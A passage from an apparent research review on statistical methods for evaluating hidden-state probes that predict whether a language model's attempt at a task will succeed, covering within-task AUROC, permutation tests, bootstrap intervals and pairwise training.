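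A linear probe cannot use this directly, because the detrended feature is uncorrelated with position in the training data. The risk is also smaller for hidden states, whose values vary almost continuously, than for features such as counts of error messages. The risk is still a reason to test a nonlinear probe on random features detrended in the same way.

### When length carries real information

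A more fundamental objection is that length may result from the uncertainty the probe is meant to detect. An uncertain model may check its work, try another method or go back over a step, all of which lengthen the text. Removing everything that correlates with length would then also remove part of the uncertainty signal.

Merzouk and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They used a linear probe to estimate how many tokens a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model still had to write when solving school arithmetic problems. The estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at the word "Wait", which often marks the start of a correction, and fell by 0.7 at other words in similar positions. The rise was measured at only 55 places, and the probe may have been responding to the word itself rather than to additional work ahead. But if the rise does reflect a discovered mistake, subtracting expected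 length would discard information that a confidence probe should use.

Removing length can lower a probe's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.69 even when the probe reads real uncertainty. Suppose the hidden state contains an exact measure of uncertainty, which separates equal numbers of successes and failures with an AUROC of 0.80, and length equals this uncertainty plus independent noise. If uncertainty and noise are normally distributed with the same variance within each outcome, length alone has an AUROC of 0.72, and the probe falls to 0.69 after the researcher removes length from the hidden state. From these three AUROCs alone, the researcher could not tell this case from one in which length is only a nuisance.

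Whether to remove the effect of length depends on what determines the length. Prompt length is fixed before the model writes anything, so it cannot result from uncertainty during the attempt. The researcher can remove its effect to see what else the probe detects. The final length of a response is much more likely to reflect how the attempt went, and it is unknown while the model is still writing.

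Comparing attempts after the same number of tokens avoids much of this conflict, because the probe can't use prefix length but can still use signs that a lot of work remains. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues come close to this by using checkpoints after a fixed number of turns, although some turns are much longer than others.

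## Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task

Matching attempts by position still lets a probe rank them by the difficulty of their tasks. Comparing each successful attempt only with failed attempts by the same model at the same task prevents this. Both attempts in a pair start from the same prompt, so nothing in the prompt can explain why one succeeded and the other failed. But far fewer pairs remain, and the result depends on how the researcher weights them.

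### Computing the estimate by hand

The within-task AUROC, A_within = ΣP_uN_uA_u / ΣP_uN_u, weights each task's own AUROC, A_u, by its number of success-failure pairs.

Take two tasks with these scores, where a higher score predicts success:

| | Successes | Failures | Pairs in the right order | A_u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 of 2 | 0.500 |
| Task 2 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 | 2 of 3 | 0.667 |

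Three of the five same-task pairs are in the right order, so A_within is 0.60. The pooled AUROC is higher, at 0.75, because six of the seven cross-task pairs are also in the right order. Those six pairs show only that task 1, which has more successes, also has higher scores.

### Weighting by pairs, failures or tasks

Averaging the two values of A_u equally gives 0.583 instead of 0.60. Weighting each task by its number of failures gives (1 × 0.500 + 3 × 0.667)/4 = 0.625. Each average is a probability, but for a different way of drawing the pair:

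| Weight of a task | The probability that a success outscores a failure when the researcher draws |
|---|---|
| Number of pairs | any same-task pair at random |
| Number of failures | a random failure, then a random success at its task |
| Equal | a random mixed task, then a random pair from it |

Pair weighting suits a test of whether the probe detects anything about the attempt, because it gives the most precise answer when every task has the same number of attempts. Failure weighting counts each failure once, so it suits a monitor for catching failed runs. This weighting corresponds to Janes and Pepe's covariate-adjusted area under the ROC curve, with failures as the cases. Equal weighting suits a system that must choose between attempts at a user's task, if users are equally likely to bring each of the mixed tasks.

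The choice of weighting matters most when success rates differ widely between problems. Bulut had 256 attempts at each of 22 maths problems. A problem with 223 failures counts 13 times as much as one with 17 under failure weighting, but only 1.8 times as much under pair weighting, because it has few successes to pair with its failures. Bulut had chosen failure weighting in advance and reported both. After four tokens, the same probe scored 0.496 with failure weighting and 0.515 with pair weighting, and the two scores differed by at most about 0.02 across ten positions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that equal weighting and other alternatives hardly changed their estimates early in a run.

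When some tasks have many more attempts than others, pair weighting can let a few heavily sampled tasks determine the result. A task with 40 attempts, half of them successful, has 400 pairs, while one with four attempts has at most four. If every task has three attempts, every mixed task has exactly two pairs, so pair weighting and equal weighting give the same result.

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) averages AUROCs within diagnosis clusters, weighting each cluster by its number of cases. For tasks with equally many attempts, this is the same as equal weighting. The study also repeats the calculation after assigning cases to clusters at random. The same check works for probes. Randomly assigning attempts to groups of the same sizes as the real tasks should leave the within-group AUROC near the pooled value. A drop that appears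 only with the real grouping therefore comes from differences between tasks, not from using small groups.

### Shuffling outcomes within each task

To test whether A_within differs from 0.5 by more than chance, the researcher shuffles outcomes among the attempts at each task. This breaks the link between each attempt and its outcome, but every task keeps the same number of successes and failures, so its difficulty does not change.

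In the two-task example, the one failure at task 1 could have been any of three attempts, and the one success at task 2 any of four. That makes 12 equally likely arrangements. Six of them put at least three of the five pairs in the right order, so the one-sided p-value of the observed 0.60 is 6/12 = 0.5. With real data there are too many arrangements to list, so the researcher draws B random shuffles and computes

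p = (1 + number of shuffles that do at least as well) / (1 + B).

The average pooled AUROC over the same shuffles is the value that differences between tasks alone would produce with these scores. In the example, it is 0.708, compared with an observed 0.75.

The quick version of the test keeps the probe's out-of-fold scores and shuffles only the outcomes used to evaluate them. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used this version to test probes of code-writing diffusion models, which revise a partly masked text instead of writing it from left to right. They list this as a statistical limitation and say that a correct test would retrain the probe after every shuffle.

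Retraining matters because results from different folds are not independent. Suppose the tasks are split into halves A and B, and the probe's weights are the difference d between the average hidden states of successes and failures. A probe trained on half A produces an average score gap of d_A·d_B between successes and failures in half B, and a probe trained on half B produces the same gap in half A. A gap that arises by chance therefore appears in both halves. In this simplified case, the chance variation in A_within is up to about 1.4 times the quick test's estimate, so the quick test gives too many significant results. The error is smaller if the probe's weights mostly reflect task difficulty, because shuffling within tasks changes such weights very little.

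*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* retrains its control probes on labels shuffled within each position, reusing only the penalty chosen for the real probe. The same procedure works with labels shuffled within each task instead.

### Correcting for many layers and positions

Researchers usually test several layers and positions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed four layers at four points in each run, which makes 16 tests per model. If the tests were independent and no probe detected anything, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 56%.

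They use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on until one fails. For any result to pass, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.003. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005, so no result could pass, however strong the signal. The test needs at least 319 shuffles, and in practice a few thousand.

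When neighbouring layers give similar scores, it is better to record the highest A_within over all layers and positions in each shuffle, then compare the observed maximum with the maxima from the shuffles. The shuffles preserve the correlations between layers, so the correction is no stricter than necessary.

The highest score across tasks should also be compared with its value under shuffled labels. Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC over problems stayed between 0.44 and 0.54, but the best single problem ranged from 0.53 to 0.76. An AUROC of 0.75 on the best of 22 problems would therefore be unremarkable. With the real labels, the best problem reached 0.92 after four tokens.

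### Resampling tasks for intervals

A confidence interval should show how much the estimate would change with a new set of tasks. The researcher draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all attempts at each drawn task, recomputes A_within, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. To compare two predictors, the researcher uses the same draws for both and computes the difference in A_within each time.

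Resampling individual attempts would not account for a probe working on some tasks and failing on others. Suppose 142 tasks each have five successes and five failures. Chance variation in the scores alone gives A_within a standard error of about 0.016. If the true A_u also varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error rises to about 0.020.

When a bootstrap resamples tasks, a task drawn twice should count twice. Miglani and colleagues' code merged repeated draws, so each task counted at most once. For a simple average over tasks, this makes the interval only about three-quarters as wide as it should be. They noticed the error and decided not to interpret their intervals. They also report that their AUROC code did not average ties. This hardly affects a linear probe on continuous hidden states, but a score that is constant within a task could get any AUROC from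 0 to 1, depending on the order of the rows.

### How small a signal the test can detect

If the scores are fixed and contain no ties, the standard deviation of A_within over within-task shuffles has an exact formula:

σ = √(ΣP_uN_u(P_u + N_u + 1)/12) / ΣP_uN_u.

In the two-task example, the sum under the root is (2 × 4 + 3 × 5)/12 = 1.92, so σ = 1.38/5 = 0.28. With only five pairs, an A_within of 0.60 could easily arise by chance.

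Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues turn σ into a boundary for the smallest effect a study can reliably detect:

0.5 + 2.8σ.

The 2.8 is 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, plus 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For 142 mixed tasks with ten attempts each, the result depends on how evenly the outcomes split:

| Outcomes at every task | Pairs | σ | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 3,550 | 0.016 | 0.545 |
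| 1 success, 9 failures (or the reverse) | 1,278 | 0.027 | 0.575 |

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 142 mixed tasks of this kind for their probe of Laguna-XS.2. They report a σ of 0.0193 and a boundary of 0.554, both between the values in the two rows. They describe the 0.0193 as a bootstrap standard error, so it also reflects differences between tasks. The boundary applies to a single test. If an effect has the smallest p-value of 16 tests, it needs a multiplier of about 3.8 to survive a Holm correction, which raises the boundary to 0.573.

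A result below the boundary doesn't show that the signal is absent. For an observed A_within of 0.513 with a standard error of 0.0193, the 95% interval runs from 0.475 to 0.551. This interval is consistent with a weak signal, but not with the strong one that a pooled AUROC of 0.85 might suggest.

### How many attempts to collect

If a model solves a task with probability q, then r independent attempts include both a success and a failure with probability

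1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r.

At a success rate of q = 0.9, the probability that a task has both successful and failed attempts is 0.34 with four attempts and 0.65 with ten. At q = 0.5, it is 0.88 with four attempts. Many tasks can be lost when success rates are close to 0 or 1. Miglani and colleagues made five attempts at each of 120 programming tasks for one comparison, and only 19 tasks had mixed outcomes. The formula for σ gives a boundary of about 0.7 for 19 such tasks.

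With a fixed budget, the researcher must choose between more tasks and more attempts per task. For 2,000 attempts at tasks with q = 0.9, the expected numbers are:

| Attempts per task | Tasks | Mixed tasks | Same-task pairs | σ | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 180 | 180 | 0.037 | 0.604 |
| 4 | 500 | 172 | 540 | 0.028 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 200 | 130 | 1,620 | 0.024 | 0.567 |
| 20 | 100 | 88 | 3,420 | 0.023 | 0.563 |

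Ten attempts per task give fewer mixed tasks than four, but three times as many pairs and a smaller σ. For M attempts in total, σ² is approximately

(r + 1) / [12M(r − 1)q(1 − q)].

Only (r + 1)/(r − 1) depends on r. It is 3 at two attempts and 1.22 at ten, and it never falls below 1. Going beyond about ten attempts therefore adds little precision. It also leaves fewer tasks, which makes the probe harder to train and the result more dependent on which tasks the researcher chose.

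However many attempts are made at each task, the within-task AUROC covers only mixed tasks, which have both successes and failures. In the SWE-agent collection, this excludes the 78% of model–task pairs that always succeeded or always failed. In many of these pairs the agent never solved the task, and stopping those runs early would save the most. The within-task AUROC cannot show whether a probe would classify those runs as failures, because there is no success at the same task to compare them with.

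The number of attempts also affects which tasks are mixed, so it changes what an equally weighted average estimates. Suppose half of the tasks have a success rate of 0.5 and half have a success rate of 0.95, and a probe's within-task AUROC is 0.6 on the harder tasks and 0.8 on the easier ones. With four attempts per task, the easier tasks make up 17% of the mixed ones, and the equally weighted average is 0.635. With 20 attempts, they make up 39% and the average rises to 0.678, although neither the probe nor the tasks have changed. Pair weighting gives about 0.63 in both cases, because a task with r attempts and success rate q has r(r − 1)q(1 − q) expected pairs, so the tasks' relative weights do not depend on r.

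### What can still differ within a pair

Two attempts at the same task share a prompt, but the text that follows can differ in length, in how soon it reaches a conclusion, and in whether it has already stated one when the probe reads it. A probe can use any of these differences to achieve a within-task AUROC above 0.5.

In the agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, a baseline based on length at a fixed checkpoint beat their hidden-state probe on pooled AUROC, but its within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503. The baseline had predicted which tasks were hard, but it was almost no better than chance at predicting which run of a given task would fail.

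Length was far more informative on two of Bulut's maths problems. Failed solutions had a median of 2,364 characters on one problem and 1,299 on the other, compared with 15,321 and 5,168 for successful ones. In these failures the model answered almost without reasoning. A probe trained on one of these problems could separate failures from successes after only four tokens. The final length was still unknown at that point, so the probe had no access to leaked information and its prediction would be useful during a run. But it predicted that the model would skip the reasoning, rather than detecting an error in reasoning under way. The probe also did well on a third problem, where successful and failed solutions had similar lengths.

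If an attempt has already stated its answer, the probe may only be detecting whether that answer is correct, so a test of prediction has to exclude such attempts. To see how well some other variable separates successes from failures, the researcher can compute a within-task AUROC for that variable alone. The researcher can then split the pairs by whether the successful or the failed attempt has the higher value of that variable, and check whether the probe works in both groups, because a good overall score can come entirely from the larger group.

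### Correct and incorrect answers to the same logic question

Kirin did all of this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. He used four answers from a 2.6-billion-parameter model to each of the 1,164 logic questions on which a baseline of token confidence and facts about the question had matched the probe. Each question gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe again read the first 48 tokens of each answer. Kirin chose this length without looking at the labels, as the longest at which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion. He excluded answers that had stated one by then. He trained the probe on individual answers, labelled correct or incorrect, and used pairs only to evaluate it.

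Among the held-out questions, 43 had both correct and incorrect answers, which gave 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%, from resampling questions), and the baseline did so in 52%. Facts about the question are the same for both answers, so the baseline could only use token confidence to tell them apart. Kirin had planned this comparison in advance.

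He then scored every answer out of fold, including those to the training questions, which gave 237 pairs from 130 questions. The probe was right in 71% of these, with an interval of 65% to 77%. For this larger set he also looked at when each answer stated its conclusion:

| Pairs | Number | Probe ranks the correct answer higher |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer concludes first | 185 | 76% |
| Correct answer concludes first | 52 | 52% |
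| All | 237 | 71% |

The 76% and the 52% are therefore a breakdown of the 71%, and the 74% comes from the smaller held-out set. Timing alone separates the pairs better than the probe does, since always picking the answer with the later conclusion would be right in 185 of 237 cases, or 78%. The probe could not apply this rule directly, because almost all the conclusions came after the 48 tokens it read, but those tokens may already indicate that the model will conclude early. Kirin concludes that the probe mostly picks out answers where the model will commit early and be wrong.

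The breakdown also suggests that timing does not fully explain the result. If the probe detected only which answer would conclude later, and did so correctly 76% of the time in both groups, it would be right in only 24% of the pairs where the correct answer concludes first. It was right in 52% of them. If the two groups were equally large, the probe would be right in about 64% of pairs overall, so it may carry some information about correctness besides timing. This is weak evidence, because 52 pairs are few and the differences in timing may be smaller in that group. Kirin also ran the timing analysis after seeing the main result.

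Much of the information is in the visible text. A word-frequency classifier given the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, and a fine-tuned language model, DeBERTa, ranked 72%. The signal may be convenient to read from the hidden states, but the test provides no evidence that they contain more of it than the words do.

The result held for other cuts from 16 to 96 tokens, where the probe ranked 63% to 74% of the held-out pairs correctly. An earlier set of logic questions gave 68% over 209 pairs. Two further tests were inconclusive:

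| Test | Pairs | Correct answer higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, same model | 253 | 53% | 45% to 61% |
| Same logic questions, related model | 102 | 57% | 46% to 67% |

The formula for σ gives a boundary of about 0.61 for 253 pairs with at most four answers per question, so the arithmetic test could easily have missed a weak signal. Timing also barely separated the arithmetic pairs, with an AUROC of 0.53. This is consistent with the probe depending on timing, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. The related model had often written little reasoning when the probe read it, so its result may reflect the text more than the model's hidden states.

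### Position bias in pairwise scorers

A scorer can also take both attempts at once and return a number s(A, B) that is positive if it ranks A higher. The order of the attempts can then affect the result. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin describes how this inflated another of his earlier results on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. He had trained a small neural network with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first.

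| Order in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Preferred reply first | 94.9% |
| Preferred reply second | 19.2% |
| Average score over both orders | 64.7% |

In 75.8% of the pairs, the network chose whichever reply came first, regardless of the order. For a preferred reply c and a rejected reply r, its score splits into a part that depends on content and a part that depends on order:

content = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)], order = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)].

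If s(c, r) = 1.6 and s(r, c) = 0.9, the content part is 0.35 and the order part is 1.25. Both scores are positive, so the network picks whichever reply comes first, but the content part correctly favours c. On average, the order part was 1.5 times as large as the content part.

Kirin had checked for this problem, but his test could not detect the network's constant preference for the first reply. He swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores before and after, which seemed to show that the scores depended on the replies' content. But adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation. The bias also affected which version of the network he chose. With the preferred reply first, accuracy peaked at 95.2% after the second round of training and fell to 62.4% by the fifth. Averaged over both orders, accuracy rose slightly, from 63.7% to 65.3%,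 with no such peak.

Randomising the order in the test removes the inflation, but the bias still adds errors. The expected accuracy is then 57.1%, the average of 94.9% and 19.2%, which is lower than the network's 64.7% when each pair is scored in both orders.

A linear scorer can avoid the problem altogether with

s(A, B) = w·(h_A − h_B).

This score is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping A and B only reverses its sign, so their order cannot affect which attempt ranks higher. Adding an offset b would break this property, because a positive b would favour whichever attempt comes first. For a nonlinear scorer g, the researcher can use ½[g(A, B) − g(B, A)], which is also antisymmetric.

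The linear score also equals w·h_A − w·h_B, the difference between two scores that each depend on a single attempt. An ordinary confidence probe with the same weights w therefore ranks every same-task pair the same way. The subtraction cancels the probe's offset and anything else it adds equally to all attempts at a task.

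## Training the probe on differences within a task

A within-task AUROC near 0.5 may mean that the hidden states contain no information about how an attempt is going, or that the probe learned the wrong direction. Researchers usually train a probe on attempts at many tasks at once. Task difficulty then predicts the outcome so well that a weaker signal about the attempt may hardly affect the probe's weights. Testing within tasks exposes this problem, but fixing it requires changing the training.

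### What pooled training learns

Any hidden state splits into three parts:

h = μ + a_task + b_attempt.

Here μ is the average over all attempts, μ + a_task is the average over attempts at one task, and b_attempt is the remainder, which averages to zero within each task.

The earlier example had 250 easy and 250 hard tasks, with nine successes in ten attempts at each easy task and one in ten at each hard one. Suppose the average easy state lies 3 units from the average hard state. Within every task, the average success lies 1 unit from the average failure, in a direction at right angles to the one separating easy from hard. Attempts with the same outcome scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that used only the direction separating success from failure would have a within-task AUROC of Φ(1/√2) = 0.76.

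The simplest linear probe uses the difference between the average success and the average failure as its weights. With all tasks pooled, this difference is

w = 0.8·D + 0.36·δ,

where D points from hard tasks to easy ones and δ points from failure to success within a task. The first term is 2.4 units long and the second only 0.36. Attempts at the same task also scatter along D, for reasons unrelated to their outcomes, and this scatter dominates the scores. The within-task AUROC is 0.54. A least-squares probe allows for the scatter when it sets its weights, but it still reaches only 0.61, however much data the researcher collects.

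Pooled training can even get a sign wrong. For a single coordinate, the pooled least-squares slope is

β_pool = ρ·β_between + (1 − ρ)·β_within,

where ρ is the share of the coordinate's variance that lies between tasks. Suppose ρ is 0.8. Between tasks, one more unit goes with a success rate 0.2 lower, but within a task it goes with one 0.3 higher. The pooled slope is −0.10, so the probe ranks attempts at the same task backwards. A coordinate that tracks length could behave like this if hard tasks produce long attempts but attempts at a given task fail by stopping too soon, as they did on two of Bulut's maths problems.

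### What a same-task difference removes and what it leaves

Subtracting one attempt from another at the same task removes both shared parts:

h_i − h_j = b_i − b_j.

The task's average state does not help a probe trained on such differences. The text that two attempts share can still affect the difference if the researcher averages hidden states over all tokens. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* notes that a shared conversation does not cancel exactly when the replies differ in length. If 100 shared tokens precede replies of 100 and 300 tokens, they make up half of one average and a quarter of the other, so a quarter of the shared part remains after subtraction. The size of this remainder depends on the replies' lengths. Averaging over the reply alone avoids this problem.

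Subtraction also leaves differences in scale between tasks. If the states at one task vary three times as much as those at other tasks, every w·b at that task is three times as large. The ranking within the task stays the same, so the test is unaffected, but the task has three times as much influence on a difference of means during training.

The problem is harder when the direction that separates successes from failures differs between tasks. In the example, suppose they differ along one direction in half of the tasks and along a perpendicular direction in the rest. A probe along the average of the two directions captures 71% of the separation in each half, and the within-task AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.69. If the two directions are opposite, they cancel, and no single linear probe can beat chance on average, even though a separate probe for each task would work. A low within-task AUROC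 after within-task training can therefore still mean that the signal exists but differs between tasks.

### Centring, pairs and conditional likelihood

*Task centring* subtracts the average of all attempts at a task from each attempt:

h̃_i = h_i − h̄_task.

The researcher then fits an ordinary probe to h̃. Each task's average state uses no outcomes, so subtracting it cannot leak labels. In a task with n attempts, leaving attempt i out of its own average only multiplies h̃_i by n/(n − 1). By contrast, leaving an attempt out of its task's success rate gives successful attempts a lower rate than failed ones. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, least squares on the centred states gives the same weights as least squares on the original states with a separate offset for each task.

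Centring does not make the pooled AUROC a good measure of attempt-level information. On an easy task, nearly all attempts succeed, so the average success is only 0.1 units from the centre. On a hard task, the average failure is 0.1 units from the centre on the other side. Pairs of an easy success and a hard failure make up 81% of all success-failure pairs, and centring shrinks the gap between their averages to 0.2 units. Even the ideal probe, with a within-task AUROC of 0.76, has a pooled AUROC of only about 0.60 on the centred states.

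The *difference of means* on centred states is

w = mean(h̃ | success) − mean(h̃ | failure).

In this average, a task with P successes and N failures has a weight proportional to PN/(P + N). A task with five successes and five failures counts 2.5, one with nine successes and one failure counts 0.9, and one with only successes or only failures counts zero.

The *pairwise logistic loss* trains directly on the order of same-task pairs:

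−Σ_tasks Σ_(i succeeded, j failed) log σ(w·(h_i − h_j)) + λ‖w‖².

Training on pairs of one success and one failure from the same task needs no task offset. A task with 16 successes and 16 failures gives 256 pairs, while a task with one success and 31 failures gives 31. *HSRM* (2026), which trains a model on hidden states to rank candidate solutions, divides each problem's loss by its number of pairs, so every problem with both successes and failures counts equally.

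*Conditional logistic regression* treats each task as one observation. It assumes that an attempt succeeds with probability σ(α_task + w·h), where α_task is an unknown offset. If k of the n attempts succeeded, the likelihood that it was these k is

exp(Σ_(i in S) w·h_i) / Σ_R exp(Σ_(i in R) w·h_i),

where S is the set that succeeded and R runs over all sets of k attempts. Every set contains k attempts, so α_task cancels. Suppose two successes score 0.8 and 0.6 and the failure scores 0.7. The three possible pairs of successes have total scores of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.3, and the likelihood of the observed pair is 0.332, almost the same as for guessing. With one success and one failure, the formula reduces to the pairwise logistic loss. For 16 successes in 32 attempts there are 601 million sets, but a recursion computes the sum without listing them.

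Fitting an ordinary logistic regression with an offset for every task makes the weights too large, because a few attempts per task are not enough to estimate the offsets accurately. With two attempts per task and no penalty, every weight is exactly twice its conditional estimate. This doesn't change the ranking of attempts, but it exaggerates the predicted differences between them.

### Scoring a single attempt

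Task centring requires several attempts at each test task, so a monitor cannot use it on the first attempt at a new task. A direction learned from pairs can score a single attempt as w·h. Weights learned from centred states can too, if the researcher applies them to the uncentred state.

However, the score of a single attempt is

w·h = w·μ + w·a_task + w·b_attempt,

and only the last term depends on the attempt. Training on differences puts no constraint on w·a_task, which may be large and have nothing to do with difficulty. The score is therefore suitable for choosing between attempts at one task, but not for a rule such as "stop below 0.3" across tasks. For such a rule, a developer could learn on the training tasks to predict w·a_task from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, then subtract the prediction.

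### PAIR

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained probes this way in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, calling the method PAIR (Phase-Aligned Intra-question Reasoning). They sampled 32 attempts per question from four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on school arithmetic, competition mathematics and a logic task. They kept all attempts at a question on the same side of the split.

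PAIR compares attempts at similar stages as well as on the same question, since the second step of one solution may set up the problem while the second step of another does the main calculation. A program finds step markers such as "Step 2" or "Next" and averages the last layer's hidden states over the four tokens before each boundary. If an attempt has L steps, step j belongs to phase

1 + round[(j − 1)(K − 1)/(L − 1)],

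where K is the most common number of steps in the training attempts. With K = 5, the third step belongs to phase 5 in an attempt of three steps, but to phase 2 in an attempt of nine. Because L is the final number of steps, PAIR's phase scores are not available during generation, like checkpoints at a fraction of the final length.

For each phase, He and colleagues standardised the states, reduced them to at most 128 principal components and minimised the pairwise logistic loss, with up to 128 pairs per question. They included each pair twice, in opposite directions with opposite labels, and kept both copies on the same side of the split.

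They used the scorer for the last phase to rank finished attempts and to choose the best of 32. For finished attempts the number of steps is known, so the phase problem does not arise. The comparison probes were trained in the ordinary way, on the correctness of one attempt per question. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the results are:

| Probe | State it reads | Within-question AUROC | Accuracy of the chosen attempt |
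|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | a quarter of the way through | 0.57 | 76.9% |
| Ordinary | third step | 0.57 | 72.9% |
| Ordinary | about 80% of the way through the steps | 0.64 | 80.2% |
| Ordinary | just before the answer | 0.72 | 81.0% |
| PAIR | last step | 0.80 | 85.9% |

PAIR had the highest AUROC in ten of the twelve combinations and tied for it in another. Its values ranged from 0.61 to 0.94.

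The table does not isolate the effect of training on pairs. The four ordinary probes were trained in the same way, yet their AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.72 depending on the position they read. PAIR also had far more training data, with 32 attempts per question instead of one. In competition mathematics, the ordinary probes had at most 350 labelled attempts, from 350 training questions, for up to 128 components. A fair test would train both kinds of probe on the same attempts and states and change only the loss.

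PAIR's PCA may also discard part of the signal, because He and colleagues fit it to the states themselves rather than to differences between states for the same question. Some of the 128 components may therefore mainly describe how questions differ. Pairwise training still worked better on the compressed states than on the uncompressed ones.

The last step comes just before the conclusion, when the solution often already contains the result. An AUROC of 0.80 at that step mostly reflects how well the probe checks a nearly complete solution. He and colleagues report that AUROC was generally lower in earlier phases. They count an answer as incorrect if their program cannot parse it, which may make some failures easy to spot.

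In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe chose among four answers to each of 39 mixed questions. It picked a correct one 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A selector that saw only the answer's length and format picked correctly 35 times. In 26 of the questions, avoiding an unparseable answer was enough to pick a correct one. After Kirin resampled until every answer was parseable, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and the surface selector on 24, a difference too small to settle which is better. He and colleagues compare PAIR only with other hidden-state probes, not with a surface selector.

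### When the training method makes a difference

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) comes closer to the fair test. It fitted one scorer with a pointwise loss and another with a pairwise loss, on the same prompts, responses and hidden states, to predict a separate reward model's ratings. Each scorer picked one of 1,000 responses to every test prompt. With at least 64 labelled responses to each training prompt, the pairwise scorer picked better ones, and the intervals for the difference excluded zero under all three reward models. With fewer responses, the advantage was less consistent. The ratings were numbers rather than pass or fail, so the threshold of 64 may not carry over to confidence probes.

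In Kirin's data on human preferences, a linear probe trained on pairs of replies picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs, and one trained on single replies did almost as well, at 60.8%. This is expected because every conversation had one preferred and one rejected reply, so each "task" had a success rate of one half and recognising the conversation could not help to predict the label. Pooled training does most harm when success rates vary between tasks, as they usually do in data for confidence probes.

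Even when success rates vary a lot, training within tasks cannot recover a signal that the inputs lack. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues planned a conditional-logit ranker in advance and trained it on same-task comparisons in the SWE-agent collection. Its inputs were observable behaviour, such as message lengths and repeated actions, rather than hidden states. Its within-task AUROC was 0.526 after one turn, 0.535 after three and 0.547 after five. Ordinary training gave 0.509 after one turn on the runs that reached a tenth turn, and 0.543 after five turns on all runs still active. The gain from within-task training is probably no more than about 0.02, though the sets of runs may not match exactly. The training objective therefore does not explain the weak early prediction from these features.

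### Correctness in diffusion models

Miglani and colleagues used the difference of means on centred states in their study of code-writing diffusion models. They averaged the hidden states over the program's tokens at the last revision, subtracted each problem's average and fitted the direction using five-fold cross-validation grouped by problem. The label was whether the program passed its tests. For DiffuCoder, a model with 7 billion parameters, the mean within-problem AUROC was 0.842, with the 19 mixed problems weighted equally.

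That value is the highest across layers, and Miglani and colleagues chose the layer using the same out-of-fold scores, with no separate holdout. With so few problems, this selection could easily inflate the AUROC by several hundredths. The model's uncertainty about its tokens, measured by entropy, had an AUROC of 0.838 and required no choice of layer. The probe's lead of 0.004 is therefore not evidence that it adds anything to entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677 on 56 problems, below the 0.703 for the log-probability of the model's output. Miglani and colleagues also didn't compare centred and uncentred training on the same attempts, so their results don't show how much centring helped.

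Still, the probes seem to detect more than style. In another test, Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing < with <=, and matched passing and failing versions by the kind of change. Probes on DiffuCoder's states distinguished passing from failing versions with an AUROC of 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another.

Adding a direction that ranks attempts well to a model's activations need not improve its attempts. Adding the passing direction to DiffuCoder's activations lowered its success rate from 43.3% to 38.8%, while random directions of the same size left it at 42.9%. Adding the opposite direction lowered it to 29.8%. He and colleagues had more success with PAIR's directions, which raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 79.3% to 84.6% in arithmetic and from 42.0% to 47.3% in competition mathematics. In logic, accuracy rose only from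 74.6% to 76.0%. Those percentages are consistent with 75 questions, of which 11 changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. He and colleagues do not report random directions as a control, so some of the changes may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

### Temporal-difference training

Xu and colleagues try to avoid question-level shortcuts in a different way, by training their value probe V̂ to agree with itself from one step to the next. With final reward r, the loss for one attempt is

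Σ_(t = 1 to T) [γV̂(s_t) − V̂(s_(t−1))]² + [r − V̂(s_T)]²,

where the discount factor γ is 0.99999, so close to 1 that it hardly matters over short texts.

But consistency between steps does not stop a probe from relying on the question. A probe that returned the task's success rate at every step would be perfectly consistent. Suppose a task has a success rate of 0.5 and, after one step, the true value becomes either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. With γ = 1, the expected losses are:

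| Prediction after the step | Loss from the step | Loss at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value, 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Task's success rate, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Halfway between, 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The first two totals are always equal when γ = 1, for any number of steps. Changes in the true value are uncorrelated from step to step, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the outcome, which is p(1 − p) for a task with success rate p. That is also the loss from predicting p throughout. The loss as written is therefore no lower for the true value than for the task's success rate, and it is lower for a prediction that moves too little than for either of them.

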